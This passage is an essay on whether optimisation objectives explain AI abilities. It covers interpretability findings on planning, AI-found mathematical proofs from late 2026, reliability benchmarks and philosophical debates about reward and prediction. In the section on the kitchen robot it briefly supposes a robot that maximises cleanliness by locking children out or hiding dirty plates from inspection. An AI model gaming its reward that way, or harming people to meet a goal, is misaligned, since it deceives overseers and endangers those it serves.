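Other networks look ahead in more limited ways. Erik Jenner and colleagues reported in 2024 that the network in the chess program Leela represents its own best move two turns ahead, and that disturbing this information worsens its choice of the current move. Lindsey and colleagues found that when Claude 3.5 Haiku writes a rhyming couplet, it activates candidate words for the end of the second line before it begins that line. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model ended the line with "habit". In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) report signs of planning in simulated foragers that had no built-in planner and learned from reward to remember patches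 of food. These cases are weaker evidence than Sokoban, because looking ahead along one line of play, or holding two candidate words, is less than a search over many plans.

The Sokoban network and the foragers learned from reward, Leela's network learned by minimising a cross-entropy loss to match the results of a separate search program, and Claude went through both kinds of training. The plans that Bush and colleagues decoded from the Sokoban network concern boxes and squares, so a network can run a search that earns reward even though it works internally with the position of a box.

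## What trained systems have done and where they fail

The strongest models of late 2026 are far too large for anyone to analyse as completely as the network that does modular addition, so most of the evidence about them comes from their behaviour. The clearest evidence is in mathematics, because a model that settles an open conjecture can't have copied the proof from its training data, and a computer can check the result line by line.

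### Two proofs that the permanent is hard to compute

On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI published proofs of a conjecture that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant made in 1979. It concerns two numbers calculated from a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. In larger tables, each product takes one number from every row and every column. The determinant subtracts half of these products and adds the rest, while the permanent adds them all. A 13 × 13 table has more than six billion products, according to NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*.

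Gaussian elimination finds the determinant of that table with fewer than 1,000 multiplications and divisions. It subtracts multiples of one row from another, which leaves the determinant unchanged. The same step changes the permanent, so elimination doesn't work for it, and the best known method takes roughly 2ⁿ steps for an n × n table. Valiant conjectured that no method built from additions and multiplications can compute the permanent while keeping the number of steps below a fixed power of n, such as n³ or n¹⁰⁰. This conjecture, written VP ≠ VNP, is an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, the unproved conjecture that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check.

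A proof has to rule out every possible method, including those that nobody has thought of. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that Anthropic's proof puts the number of steps at no less than about

$$e^{c(\ln n)^{4/3}}=n^{\,c(\ln n)^{1/3}}$$

for some positive constant c. The exponent on the right grows without limit, so the bound eventually overtakes any fixed power of n. It does so slowly. If c were 1, the bound would reach n² at a table size of about 3,000 and n³ at about 530 billion. OpenAI's bound has 5/4 in place of 4/3 and is therefore slightly weaker. Both lie far below 2ⁿ, so the true difficulty of the permanent remains open.

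Both proofs use an elaborate compression followed by diagonalisation, one of the oldest techniques in the field. Diagonalisation constructs something that differs from every item on a list. Given the strings 010, 111 and 001, for example, flipping the first digit of the first, the second digit of the second and the third digit of the third gives 100, which differs from each string in at least one place. Researchers had spent years on a different approach, Ketan Mulmuley's Geometric Complexity Theory, trying to show how large a determinant must be to reproduce a permanent. The new proofs also resolve that question, without using Mulmuley's methods.

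### Three days on a conjecture from 2008

Quantum computers can be exponentially faster than ordinary ones at some tasks, such as factoring large numbers, because those tasks contain a pattern that a quantum algorithm can exploit. In 2008, Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured that on random data, which almost never contain such a pattern, quantum computers have no exponential advantage in how many times they must read the data. The startup Physical Superintelligence announced a proof of the conjecture on 6 November 2026.

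Root.cz's *Důkaz významné matematické domněnky o kvantových počítačích nalezen s pomocí AI* outlines the mathematics. After a quantum computer has read its data T times, the probability that it answers "yes" is a polynomial in the input bits, of degree at most 2T. According to the conjecture, if such a polynomial has low degree and varies substantially between inputs, at least one bit must have a substantial influence on it. An ordinary computer can then imitate the quantum one by repeatedly reading the most influential remaining bit and putting its value into the polynomial, until the unread bits hardly affect the polynomial's value.

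The theorem excludes cases like a majority vote among a million people, where the result can go either way but a single vote almost never changes it. A polynomial that computes a majority needs a very high degree, which a quantum computer can't reach with only a few reads. The proof builds on work by Shachar Lovett, Jiapeng Zhang and David Reimer. Its new step is an inequality derived by using determinants to pair up binary inputs in a special way.

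The company's research system ran several instances of an Anthropic model that was not yet public. Infobae's *Una startup dice que una IA inédita de Anthropic resolvió un problema* (2026) reports that the system had a complete proof on the third day and later improved the result twice. Models also wrote the mathematical statements, the first draft of the paper and the version for the proof checker. David Turturean, a company researcher, built the system, gave it the problem, reviewed the paper and took responsibility for its correctness. Four Stanford University researchers, who had proved a special case that August, read the proof and called it an enormous result.

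### The model, the search, the checker and the people

People contributed more to some results than to others. Anthropic's paper on VP ≠ VNP lists an internal research model as its author. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* reports that the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge steered Claude towards a promising approach to the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. Alpöge wrote that Claude far outpaced him near the end.

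On the same day as the VP ≠ VNP proofs, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published an algorithm that finds the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. It runs in time proportional to the network's size, without using randomness. The problem had been open for decades, and the computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz had spent about two years on it. Khanna and colleagues credit the main ideas entirely to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which had very little intellectual help from people. The three researchers verified the argument and rewrote it more simply.

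The proofs are usually checked in Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs. A small piece of code called the kernel confirms that each step follows from basic axioms. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that using one program to check another isn't circular here, because Lean's kernel follows fixed logical rules, unlike a statistical model. Programmers have also written the kernel independently in several languages, so a bug in one version is unlikely to recur in the others. Anthropic's VP ≠ VNP proof passed three independent checkers.

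Lean can't check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. If someone wants to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes but writes "two odd numbers" by mistake, Lean will accept a proof of this easy fact. A person therefore has to read the statement and its definitions, which are usually much shorter than the proof. In the Riemann case, the proof is about 17 million lines long.

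In September 2026, Lance Fortnow noted on his blog Computational Complexity (2026) that mathematicians no longer need to write Lean code themselves, now that models can write it. He suspected that the de Bruijn factor, the length of a formal proof divided by the length of the human one, is very large in complexity theory, which would explain why researchers had formalised so few of its theorems. Ten weeks later, both VP ≠ VNP proofs came with Lean versions.

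A reliable checker also makes search much more powerful. If a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a correct proof, 5,000 independent attempts give it a 99.3 per cent chance of at least one success. Without a checker, a correct proof would be lost among thousands of plausible failures. But search works only if the attempts are good enough. A program that typed random characters from an alphabet of 30 would face about 10¹⁴⁷⁷ possible texts of 1,000 characters. Training has to supply proposals far better than random, and it also produced the model's ability to criticise and repair its own attempts. Measuring the contributions of training and search separately would require running the same model with and without the surrounding system.

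Formalising a known proof is a different achievement from finding a new one. Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* reports that Claude translated the proof into Lean in 11 days, proving 30,300 smaller theorems along the way. Kevin Buzzard, who holds a five-year grant to do the same work, says in The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* that the result teaches us nothing about mathematics. His remark doesn't apply to the proofs of November 2026, which settled open questions.

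### Choosing experiments and solving unfamiliar puzzles

Most research has no equivalent of Lean. In machine learning, a scientist has to decide which experiments are worth running and what the results mean. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested models on these skills with eight open-ended research tasks. Each model designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, but the same coding agent ran the experiments for every model, so being a better programmer gave no advantage.

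Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts. The efficiency of the leading models on this test has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The result bears only partly on Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficient learning, because his formula also accounts for prior knowledge, and Opus 5.5 was trained on far more text about machine learning than any expert could read.

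In Chollet's ARC puzzles, a solver sees a few examples of coloured grids being transformed and must apply the same rule to a new grid. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 per cent on the first version of the test, and 87.5 per cent when it used 172 times as much computing. The gain of about 12 points is a rare direct measurement of what extra search at run time can add. Chollet noted that o3 still failed some very easy puzzles. On the harder second version, released in March 2025, the leading models at first scored only a few per cent. By February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached 84.6 per cent.

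### Easy questions, asked more than once

Models fail on easy problems less often than they used to, but they still fail. Kelly and colleagues (2026) built *Humanity's First Exam*, a set of 544 questions that people find easy, from questions that some model had previously got wrong. On a single try, the five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 per cent of them correctly. Their average fell to 86 per cent when a model had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of each question.

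If a model could not answer 3 per cent of the questions and always got the rest right, its score would stay at 97 per cent however often the questions were repeated. The drop of about 11 points must therefore come from questions that the model answers correctly only some of the time. By comparison, a model with an independent 97 per cent chance of success on each try would get five in a row right about 86 per cent of the time.

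Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text. This makes sense if the error occurs before the reasoning starts, as when a model misreads the position of a clock hand and then works out the time from it. Kelly and colleagues conclude that ordinary benchmarks measure the hardest tasks a model can do and miss the easy ones it fails. But because they started from known failures, their percentages don't show how often models fail on easy questions in everyday use.

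Models can be this unreliable and still succeed at research mathematics. A chain of 100 steps, each with a 97 per cent chance of being right, would be free of errors only about 5 per cent of the time. But if Lean rejects a faulty step, the model can try again, and the finished proof leaves out the failed attempts. A model asked to count the chairs in a photograph has no such check on its answer.

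### Cleverness and intelligence

Aaronson (2026), in *Every call*, calls the new systems "newly superhuman AI mathematicians". According to RBC-Ukraine's *Прорив після 47 років пошуків*, Tom Gur, a computer scientist at Cambridge, called the progress on VP ≠ VNP unprecedented and said decades of mathematical work seemed to have happened in days. These are judgements about results, and whether the results show intelligence is more controversial.

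In December 2025, the mathematician Terence Tao said he doubted that current tools were close to genuine artificial general intelligence, but thought that "artificial general cleverness" was becoming a reality. He meant the ability to solve broad classes of complex problems by more or less ad hoc means, which might include brute force, chance or tricks from the training data. He compared the effect to a magic trick, which impresses people less once they know how it works. Tao sees cleverness and intelligence as much more separate in AI tools than in people, where they tend to go together.

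Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks took the opposite view in a comment in *Nature* in February 2026, arguing that current systems already have human-level general intelligence by reasonable standards. Their standard is competence across many fields, with enough depth in each. It doesn't require perfection or mastery of every field, which no person has, or humanlike thinking, which an intelligent alien might lack. People infer intelligence in one another from what they say and do, without inspecting the brain, and the four see no good reason to apply a stricter test to machines.

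The argument for equal treatment is strong against critics who demand a harder test each time a machine passes one. Its weakness is that the same test result supports fewer conclusions about a model than about a person, even if both face the same standard. Tests of people are informative because human abilities tend to occur together. Someone who can prove a new theorem in complexity theory can almost certainly count the chairs in a photograph. *Humanity's First Exam* shows that abilities combine differently in models. Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks can reply that this calls for more tests, and models already pass a very wide range of them.

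Mathematical results from 2026 also make it harder to call these systems' methods ad hoc, as Tao does, because a single approach solved several old problems. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* describes nine further papers that OpenAI published on 24 November. One proves that the best possible method for multiplying two n × n tables of numbers takes about n²·²⁵ steps. Doubling the size of the tables then multiplies the work by about 4.8, compared with 8 for the method taught in school. The article adds that many of the new results come from a common framework based on the geometry of tensors, which are tables with more than two dimensions.

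Nobody can yet say how ad hoc the longest proofs are. Alex Kontorovich, who chairs the mathematics department at Rutgers University, accepted that the computer had checked the Riemann proof. "Does that mean I understand it? Not yet," he said in Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026). Alpöge wrote that he was presenting a complete argument before mastering the mathematics around it. Aaronson also considered the proof of his own conjecture correct without fully understanding it, according to UA.News' *AI at PSI helped solve an 18-year quantum computing problem*. Until people work out the main ideas, the 17 million lines could contain a deep new theory, a vast collection of special cases or some of both.

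### What behaviour can refute

One example is enough to disprove a claim that no optimised system can do something. An optimised system's proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture disproves the claim that such systems can only repeat arguments from their training data. The proof uses ideas from Lovett, Zhang and Reimer, but human mathematicians also build on earlier work, and no mathematician had found the inequality that completed it.

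Failures are weaker evidence than successes about what optimisation can produce. In early 2025, trained models couldn't do the second ARC test, but within a year they could. Failures on easy questions do show that a particular model is unreliable, which matters to anyone who depends on it.

Success at a task does not settle whether performing it is enough for intelligence. Some critics imagine a machine that looks up all its replies in a table, and they hold that intelligence requires a certain kind of mechanism. Someone who shares that view can accept every one of these proofs and still disagree with the *Nature* comment. However, the proofs do make a lookup table an implausible account of these systems, since nobody could have stored the answer to a question that was still open.

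Understanding is easier to test further because it should show in explanations and new applications. A model's explanation of its own proof would be some evidence, though Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it did addition didn't match the method it had used. A more demanding test would be to give the model a new problem where the central idea of its proof applies but the details don't, and see whether it recognises which parts have to change.

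## Does naming the objective explain the ability?

The companies behind the new proofs know which objectives they used in training, but nobody can yet explain in detail how the models arrive at their ideas. An objective might still explain an ability by showing why training produced it. *Reward is enough*, by Silver, Singh and colleagues at DeepMind (2021), makes the strongest case for this view. The paper hypothesises that intelligence and its abilities serve to maximise reward.

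### The squirrel and the kitchen robot

"Reward is enough" gives the example of a squirrel whose brain keeps hunger as low as possible. In a real forest, that takes perception to identify good nuts, planning to choose where to bury them, memory to find them again, and some social intelligence, because a squirrel can bluff about its hiding places to prevent theft. A kitchen robot rewarded only for cleanliness would have to tell clean plates from dirty ones, follow conversations well enough to predict the next mess, and encourage young children to make less of it. Neither example requires anyone to set a separate objective for memory or language.

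Silver and colleagues argue that reward maximisation explains more than studying each ability on its own. An engineer who trains a program to tell crocodiles from logs has specified what the ability does, but not why an animal would have it. Reward explains why, since an animal that mistakes a crocodile for a log may not survive. It also explains why an animal's abilities work together, because they all serve the same goal.

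The main evidence from AI in "Reward is enough" is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself. Its reward was 0 until the last move, and then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. In Go it learned to balance territory against influence, and in chess it learned to keep its king safe and its pieces mobile. Nobody rewarded these skills separately. But the reward was the same in both games, so the rules of the games, not the reward, explain why AlphaZero protects a king in one and surrounds territory in the other.

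Silver and colleagues accept that the environment matters but suggest that the choice of reward may matter much less. In a world as complex as ours, an agent that earned one point for every round pebble it collected might have to learn about tides, use tools and build a company. This makes the hypothesis a bolder claim about how readily intelligence arises, but it makes the reward less useful for explaining particular abilities, because naming the actual reward adds little if nearly any other would have led to the same ability.

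### Is the explanation circular?

Herbert Roitblat, in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), objects that the hypothesis is circular. Silver and colleagues describe intelligence as a flexible ability to achieve goals and measure success by reward, which makes intelligence the ability to maximise reward. But they also use reward maximisation to explain where intelligence comes from. Roitblat compares this to a joke in Molière's play *The Imaginary Invalid*, in which a candidate doctor says that opium causes sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power.

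The objection applies to the general statement but not to the squirrel example. If "intelligent" just means "good at earning reward", saying that whatever earns a lot of reward will be intelligent is empty. But a biologist can test a squirrel's memory without knowing anything about its reward. The claim "squirrels remember where they bury nuts because forgetful ones go hungry" could also be false, for example if squirrels found all their nuts by smell.

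Biologists have tested explanations of this kind. In 2002, Vladimir Pravosudov and Nicola Clayton compared Alaskan and Colorado black-capped chickadees, small birds that hide food for the winter. Under the same laboratory conditions, the Alaskan birds hid more food and found it again more efficiently. They also did better on a spatial memory test, but not on a similar test that didn't depend on location. One would expect these results if harsh winters favour birds that remember where their food is, and the experiment could have turned out otherwise.

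Another weakness is that the hypothesis does not specify how an agent learns. Silver and colleagues write that in a rich environment, any behaviour that maximises reward must exhibit the abilities that intelligence involves. This is true by definition if the maximum cannot be reached without those abilities, but no real animal or program reaches it, so whether the abilities actually appear depends on the learning method. Silver and colleagues do not guarantee how quickly an agent will learn, and by a good agent they mean one that does well at maximising reward, perhaps with algorithms that nobody has discovered yet.

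### Chomsky's objection to Skinner

Roitblat sees the hypothesis as a return to behaviourism, the school of psychology that explained behaviour by past rewards and punishments. So does Vacslav Glukhov, a researcher at JPMorgan Chase, in *Reward is not enough*. The behaviourist B. F. Skinner extended this kind of explanation to language in 1957. Chomsky attacked his account at length in *A Review of B. F. Skinner's Verbal Behavior* (1959).

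In Skinner's experiments, a rat pressed a bar and received a food pellet. According to his law of conditioning, a response becomes stronger when a reinforcing stimulus follows it. But Skinner defined a reinforcing stimulus as one that makes a response stronger, so Chomsky calls the law a tautology. The circularity matters little in a laboratory, where an experimenter can find out that pellets reinforce one response and then predict that they will reinforce another.

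Ordinary speech allows no such check. If someone looks at a painting and says "Dutch", Skinner attributes the word to subtle properties of the painting. If the person instead says that it hangs too low, Skinner has to credit some other property, which he can identify only after hearing the remark. He also says that writers are reinforced because their work may reach readers centuries later. Chomsky concludes that "reinforced" has become another word for wanting or liking something and explains nothing.

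Chomsky also cites evidence that animals can learn without an obvious reward. Once experimenters put food in a maze, rats that had already explored it without finding food made markedly fewer errors than rats that had not. Monkeys learned to tell objects apart when the only reward was looking out of a window for 30 seconds. A defender can say that these animals satisfied a drive to explore, but this explanation is again circular if the only evidence for the drive is that the animals learned.

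Chomsky's objection applies only partly to machine learning. An engineer writes the reward into a program before training starts, so the prediction that rewarding correct answers will make them more common can turn out to be false. In the ImageNet experiment, the network trained with plain REINFORCE was rewarded for correct guesses but hardly improved. The objection applies fully only when someone sees an ability and then infers that it must have served some reward.

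### What reward has to work with

Roitblat also argues that rewards select among the available behaviours but can't create new ones. A mouse in a cave doesn't learn to fly and navigate by sonar as a bat does. People gave AlphaZero the rules of each game from the start, along with a way to represent the board and a method for searching through possible moves.

This is right about a single round of selection, but repeated selection can build up behaviour that nobody supplied. Suppose a task takes ten steps with ten options each, and only one sequence works. Guessing whole sequences at random would take ten billion tries on average. If every correct step earns a reward, a learner that keeps what works needs about ten tries per step, or 100 in total. Skinner trained animals in a similar way. But the example also supports Roitblat's larger point, because the reward for finishing the task can be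 the same in both cases, so it can't explain why only one learner succeeds.

Glukhov distinguishes more sharply between optimisation and invention, using the example of sending data over a noisy channel. Sending each of four bits three times takes 12 bits, and a majority vote corrects one error in each group of three. An optimiser could find the best number of repetitions. A block code instead adds a few check bits calculated from the data bits. Richard Hamming's 1950 code adds three check bits to four data bits and corrects any single error among the seven. Glukhov maintains that no agent trained on a single reward could reinvent such codes.

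The limit in this example comes from the choice of what to search. Each of Hamming's check bits records whether a particular group of data bits contains an odd number of ones. Each check bit has 16 possible groups, which gives 4,096 possible codes of this kind, and a computer can quickly try them all. The inventive step was to think of check bits. The new inequality in the proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture is evidence that trained systems can take inventive steps too, although the model that found it had probably learned from human writing as well as from reward.

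In his best-known example, Glukhov answers the kitchen robot by pointing out that it could also maximise cleanliness by getting rid of the utensils, the pets, the children and their parents. People would have to add constraints to prevent this, and check them again whenever a child or pet joined the family. Such a robot would still need perception and planning, so the example doesn't refute the idea that reward can produce intelligence. But it does show that the words "maximise cleanliness" don't determine which abilities will appear. A robot might keep the kitchen equally clean by learning to reason with children or by learning to lock them out. Silver and colleagues suggest that a person could judge the cleanliness by occasional inspection, but a robot might then learn to hide the dirty plates.

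Some features may not serve any reward. Roitblat cites a 1979 paper by the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin about the spandrels of St Mark's in Venice, the roughly triangular spaces between its arches. The spandrels exist because arches leave such spaces, although their decoration fits so well that they look like the purpose of the design. Glukhov adds that most genetic variation has little effect on fitness. Trained models have similar by-products, like the headings that spread because they happened to accompany correct answers. To explain an ability by a reward, a researcher therefore has to show that the ability itself helped to earn the reward.

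Glukhov is less convincing when he argues that reproductive success can't have driven human evolution because people usually have one baby at a time. Fitness depends on how many offspring survive to reproduce. A mother who has three children and raises them all leaves more descendants than one who has ten and raises only two.

### Prediction and explanation

A similar dispute concerns prediction, the objective that language models start with. In *The False Promise of ChatGPT*, Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull (2023) use a falling apple to distinguish prediction from explanation. "The apple will fall if I open my hand" is a prediction. An explanation adds that any such object would fall, and that the apple would not have fallen without gravity. They regard explanation as the mark of true intelligence and say machine learning offers only description and prediction.

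They support this with testable claims about language. One is that a program may well misread "John is too stubborn to talk to" as meaning that John won't talk to anyone, by analogy with "John ate", which means that John ate something. Current models interpret the sentence correctly, but this doesn't show whether they follow the grammatical rule that linguists would give.

The essay also claims that such programs learn humanly possible and humanly impossible languages with equal ease. In 2024, Julie Kallini and colleagues trained small language models on English and on altered versions of it, including some in which the words of each sentence were shuffled. The models learned ordinary English more easily. Aaronson, in *The False Promise of Chomskyism*, noted that even many experts critical of language models declined to defend the essay. But the distinction between prediction and explanation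 doesn't depend on these examples, since a system could predict every fall correctly without representing gravity.

In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), the physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, objects to any fixed objective. He equates understanding with explanatory knowledge, which people create by guessing explanations and criticising them. Adjusting probabilities to fit evidence can only select among existing guesses. Deutsch also denies that the search for understanding has a predetermined objective, because people revise their objectives as they learn. A chess engine improves by confining its attention to moves likely to win, whereas a general intelligence could decide mid-game to play the most interesting move or invent a new game.

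Deutsch concludes that building such an intelligence will require people to stop training programs to meet a testable objective. This doesn't follow, because a trained system need not pursue the objective it was trained to meet. His own account of human evolution is a counterexample. He argues that natural selection favoured our ancestors' brains because they preserved cultural knowledge. To copy a complicated skill such as making fire, a learner had to guess what each action was for, which took creativity. The same creativity later produced science. On this account, a process that favoured faithful copying created beings who choose their own goals.

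Silver and colleagues also think prediction falls short, but for a practical reason. Prediction gives no principle for choosing actions, and existing data may not contain the behaviour that a new problem needs. For example, they point out that a large collection of recordings of squirrels gathering nuts is unlikely to show how to build a nut harvester.

### Prediction as compression

Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, gave the best-known defence of prediction in a 2023 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that predicting the next token well means understanding the reality that led to it. People's thoughts, feelings and ideas affect what they write, so a system that predicts their writing well enough must work out something about them.

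The argument relies on an exact link between prediction and compression. If a model gives the next word a probability of p, a suitable code can store that word in about −log₂ p bits, which is one bit when p is one half. The cross-entropy loss on that word, measured in bits, is also −log₂ p, so a lower loss means a smaller file.

To count as real compression, however, the total has to include the model:

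$$L(M)+L(D\mid M)<L(D)$$

L(M) is the length of the model, L(D|M) is the length of the data when encoded with the model's help, and L(D) is the length of the data without the model. Take a sequence of 1,000 letters that alternates between A and B. Without a model, it takes 1,000 bits. A program that repeats "AB" predicts every letter, so if the program takes 100 bits, the total is 100 bits. A table that stores the whole sequence also predicts every letter, but it takes 1,000 bits, so it saves nothing. The total length distinguishes the program from the table, even though both have a loss of zero.

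This helps the argument about language models, because they are small compared with their training data. The Apertus model with 8 billion parameters was first trained on 15 trillion tokens. If each parameter takes 16 bits, the model has less than a hundredth of a bit per token. It can store some passages word for word, especially ones that occur often, but most of its success at prediction must come from regularities that many passages share.

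These regularities can still be shallow. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, imagine a stenographer who rewrites the astronomer Tycho Brahe's catalogue of planetary positions in shorthand. The result is much shorter but gives no new insight into the planets. Kepler's laws also shorten the catalogue, but by capturing how the planets move. Queloz and Beckmann conclude that understanding leads to compression but isn't the same thing. A defender of Sutskever's argument can reply that shorthand can shorten the catalogue only by a limited amount, and that better compression eventually requires something like Kepler's laws. The argument then depends on how low the loss has to be.

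### How low is low enough?

Sutskever has illustrated the argument with a detective story. To predict the name of the murderer at the end, a model has to work out the clues, the lies and the motives. But the name contributes very little to the average loss. Suppose a novel has 100,000 tokens and a model's loss averages 3 bits per token, or 300,000 bits in all. If there are ten equally likely suspects, a blind guess adds 3.3 bits at the point where the detective reveals the name. After that, the model can copy the name from the text. Solving the crime lowers the loss on the whole novel by about a thousandth of 1 per cent, so a model could come extremely close to the lowest possible loss without solving any mysteries.

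The argument is sound in one respect. A model with the lowest possible loss would give every continuation its correct probability, so it would have to take account of everything in the earlier text that affects what comes next. But the lowest possible loss is the entropy of human writing, which nobody knows, so nobody can say how far a model is from reaching it.

Although a model learns by imitating human writing, reaching the lowest possible loss could require more than the writers can do. Someone who multiplies 89 by 97 and writes "8,633 = 89 × 97" has done one multiplication, but a model that has to predict what follows "8,633 =" must find the factors. If the factors were secret primes of several hundred digits each, no known method could find them on an ordinary computer in a reasonable time. So an objective can reward an ability that training will not produce.

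Evidence from real models fits this picture. *How scaling changes model behavior* (Interconnects) notes that small improvements in loss could be disproportionately valuable. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) identifies two problems with forecasting a model's abilities from its average loss. The average hides changes in the loss on particular tokens, and no simple formula describes how performance on every task changes. Beren (2026), in *Whence the Fractals in our Stars*, describes networks as very general compressors of the structure in their data. On this view, further training lowers the loss mainly by capturing rarer and rarer features, so whether a given ability appears depends on whether it is among them.

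In November 2025, Sutskever told Patel that models generalise dramatically worse than people. By his argument, their loss was presumably not yet low enough. Sean Goedecke describes another possible explanation, that models have not trained long enough to "grok" their core subjects, as the small networks did when they switched from memorising sums to calculating them. Low training loss would not show whether that switch had happened.

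### Four questions about one ability

Much of this dispute comes from giving one answer to several different questions. In his book *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which to explain a system that processes information, using a cash register as an example. At the computational level, the register adds, and addition is the right operation because shoppers expect the total to be the same whatever the order of the goods and whether they pay for them together or in two batches. At the level of representation and algorithm, the register might add decimal digits from right to left and carry the one, or it might use binary numbers. At the level of implementation, it might consist of cogs or transistors.

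A training objective concerns how a system came about, so it doesn't belong to any of these levels. It can suggest what the system computes. For example, a network trained to give the right answers to sums modulo 113 probably adds modulo 113, at least on the sums in its training data. But the objective doesn't reveal which algorithm the network uses. Silver and colleagues make the same point when they call their hypothesis "agnostic to the nature of the agent".

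Marr's levels don't cover how an ability originated, which natural selection explains for living things. Bats that can find insects in the dark have more to eat and leave more descendants, which helps explain why bats have sonar. To explain how sonar works, a biologist has to study the bat. It emits a high-pitched call and uses the delay of the echo to judge distance. Nightjars also catch insects at night, but they find them by sight, so the advantage of hunting in the dark doesn't determine the method.

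The same questions apply to a trained network:

| Question | Sonar in bats | Addition in the small transformer |
|---|---|---|
| What does the process optimise? | In effect, reproductive success | Cross-entropy, with a penalty on large parameters |
| Why did the ability arise? | It helped bats to catch insects in the dark | Calculating allowed a low loss with smaller parameters |
| How does it work? | The bat times the echoes of its calls | The network treats numbers as angles and combines them |
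| Is it understanding? | Depends on what understanding requires | Depends on what understanding requires |

An engineer can read the code to find out what training optimises. To explain why an ability arose, researchers also need to know about the data or environment, the model's starting point and the other solutions training could have found. The best test is to change the objective or the data, train again and see whether the ability disappears. Biologists can seldom rerun evolution like this, so Silver and colleagues' explanation is easier to test in machines than in animals.

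An objective can therefore explain why a system has an ability, given enough knowledge of the circumstances. It can't replace an account of how the ability works, and it doesn't settle whether the ability amounts to understanding. Silver and colleagues count any information inside the agent as knowledge, which would include a table of memorised answers. Queloz and Beckmann require an internal model of how the parts of a subject are related, so on their definition the answer depends on the mechanism. Deutsch requires the ability to create new explanations.

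Queloz and Beckmann think the objective affects the form understanding takes. People have to convince others that they know what they are doing and teach what they know in a limited time, so they favour a few simple principles. A system trained only to predict accurately doesn't have to do either, so Queloz and Beckmann expect it to develop what they call opaque understanding, which allows good predictions but is too complex for anyone to follow.

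## Philosophical positions on whether optimisation is enough for intelligence

Whether a system with opaque understanding would be intelligent depends on what intelligence requires. Some philosophers and AI researchers think results are enough. Others think intelligence requires a certain kind of internal process, words that mean something to the system using them, or goals that are the system's own.

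### Achieving goals

John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", defined intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". This excludes strength and money, which help people achieve goals but aren't computational. In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (McCarthy, 2007), he adds that "Is this machine intelligent?" has no yes-or-no answer because intelligence involves many mechanisms. He calls a program "somewhat intelligent" if it performs well using the few that people understand.

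Richard Sutton, who proposed the reward hypothesis, uses the same definition. Bowling and colleagues reason that if intelligence is the ability to achieve goals and, as the hypothesis holds, pursuing any goal amounts to maximising a reward, then solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build AI. In a conversation on AIhub, Sutton says that a system with a general ability to maximise reward is intelligent "almost by definition".

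The usual objection is that this definition includes too much. A thermostat meets it by achieving the goal of keeping a room at 20 degrees, and McCarthy accepted this. According to *7 John McCarthy Papers in 7 Weeks* (2012), he credited the thermostat with three possible beliefs (the room is too hot, too cold or OK) and one goal (the room should be OK).

Sutton's answer borrows an idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. According to the reading notes *Rich Sutton*, having a goal is a relation between a system and an observer. For example, a house's residents can best understand its thermostat through its goal, while a technician repairing it needs to know the mechanism. Notes on a later paper by Sutton, *sutton2020john*, give the resulting definition: a system achieves goals if an observer learns more from the results it produces than from its inner workings.

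This seems to make intelligence depend on the observer's ignorance, because someone who could calculate the behaviour of every neuron in a brain would not need to mention goals. Dennett replied that such an observer would miss a real pattern. An investor can order shares by telephone, by letter or in person. These actions have little in common physically, but an observer who knows that she wants to buy the shares can predict the same result each time.

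### Is predicting the next word a goal?

In *Richard Sutton*, an interview with Patel from September 2025, Sutton called having a goal the essence of intelligence and denied that language models have one. Patel suggested that their goal is to predict the next token. Sutton answered that this isn't a goal because it doesn't change the world; the predictions don't influence the tokens that arrive. He also said that a language model can't check whether it said the right thing, because its training doesn't define a right thing to say, whereas in reinforcement learning the right action is the one that brings reward.

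This is a fair description of pretraining. A model that learns from a detective novel can't affect who committed the murder. The description fits a model in use less well, because every word the model writes becomes part of the text it has to continue. Sutton also made an exception for mathematics, where he said a system can have the goal of finding a proof. The proofs of November 2026 fall under that exception.

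Sutton also complains that nothing surprises a language model, meaning that unexpected events don't change it. Patel pointed out that a model may notice that its approach to a mathematics problem is wrong and try another, but Sutton counts only lasting changes to the network. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026), he objects that a model's weights never change during conversations with people. According to the page's introduction, he rates language models as roughly a quarter of intelligence.

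Sutton's remedy is still a form of optimisation. He wants to give each weight its own learning rate, so that learning from new examples preserves most old knowledge, and to keep adding units with random weights, which are then tested during training. He thinks this would cure catastrophic forgetting, which Ibias considers unavoidable for optimisers.

### Optimisation power

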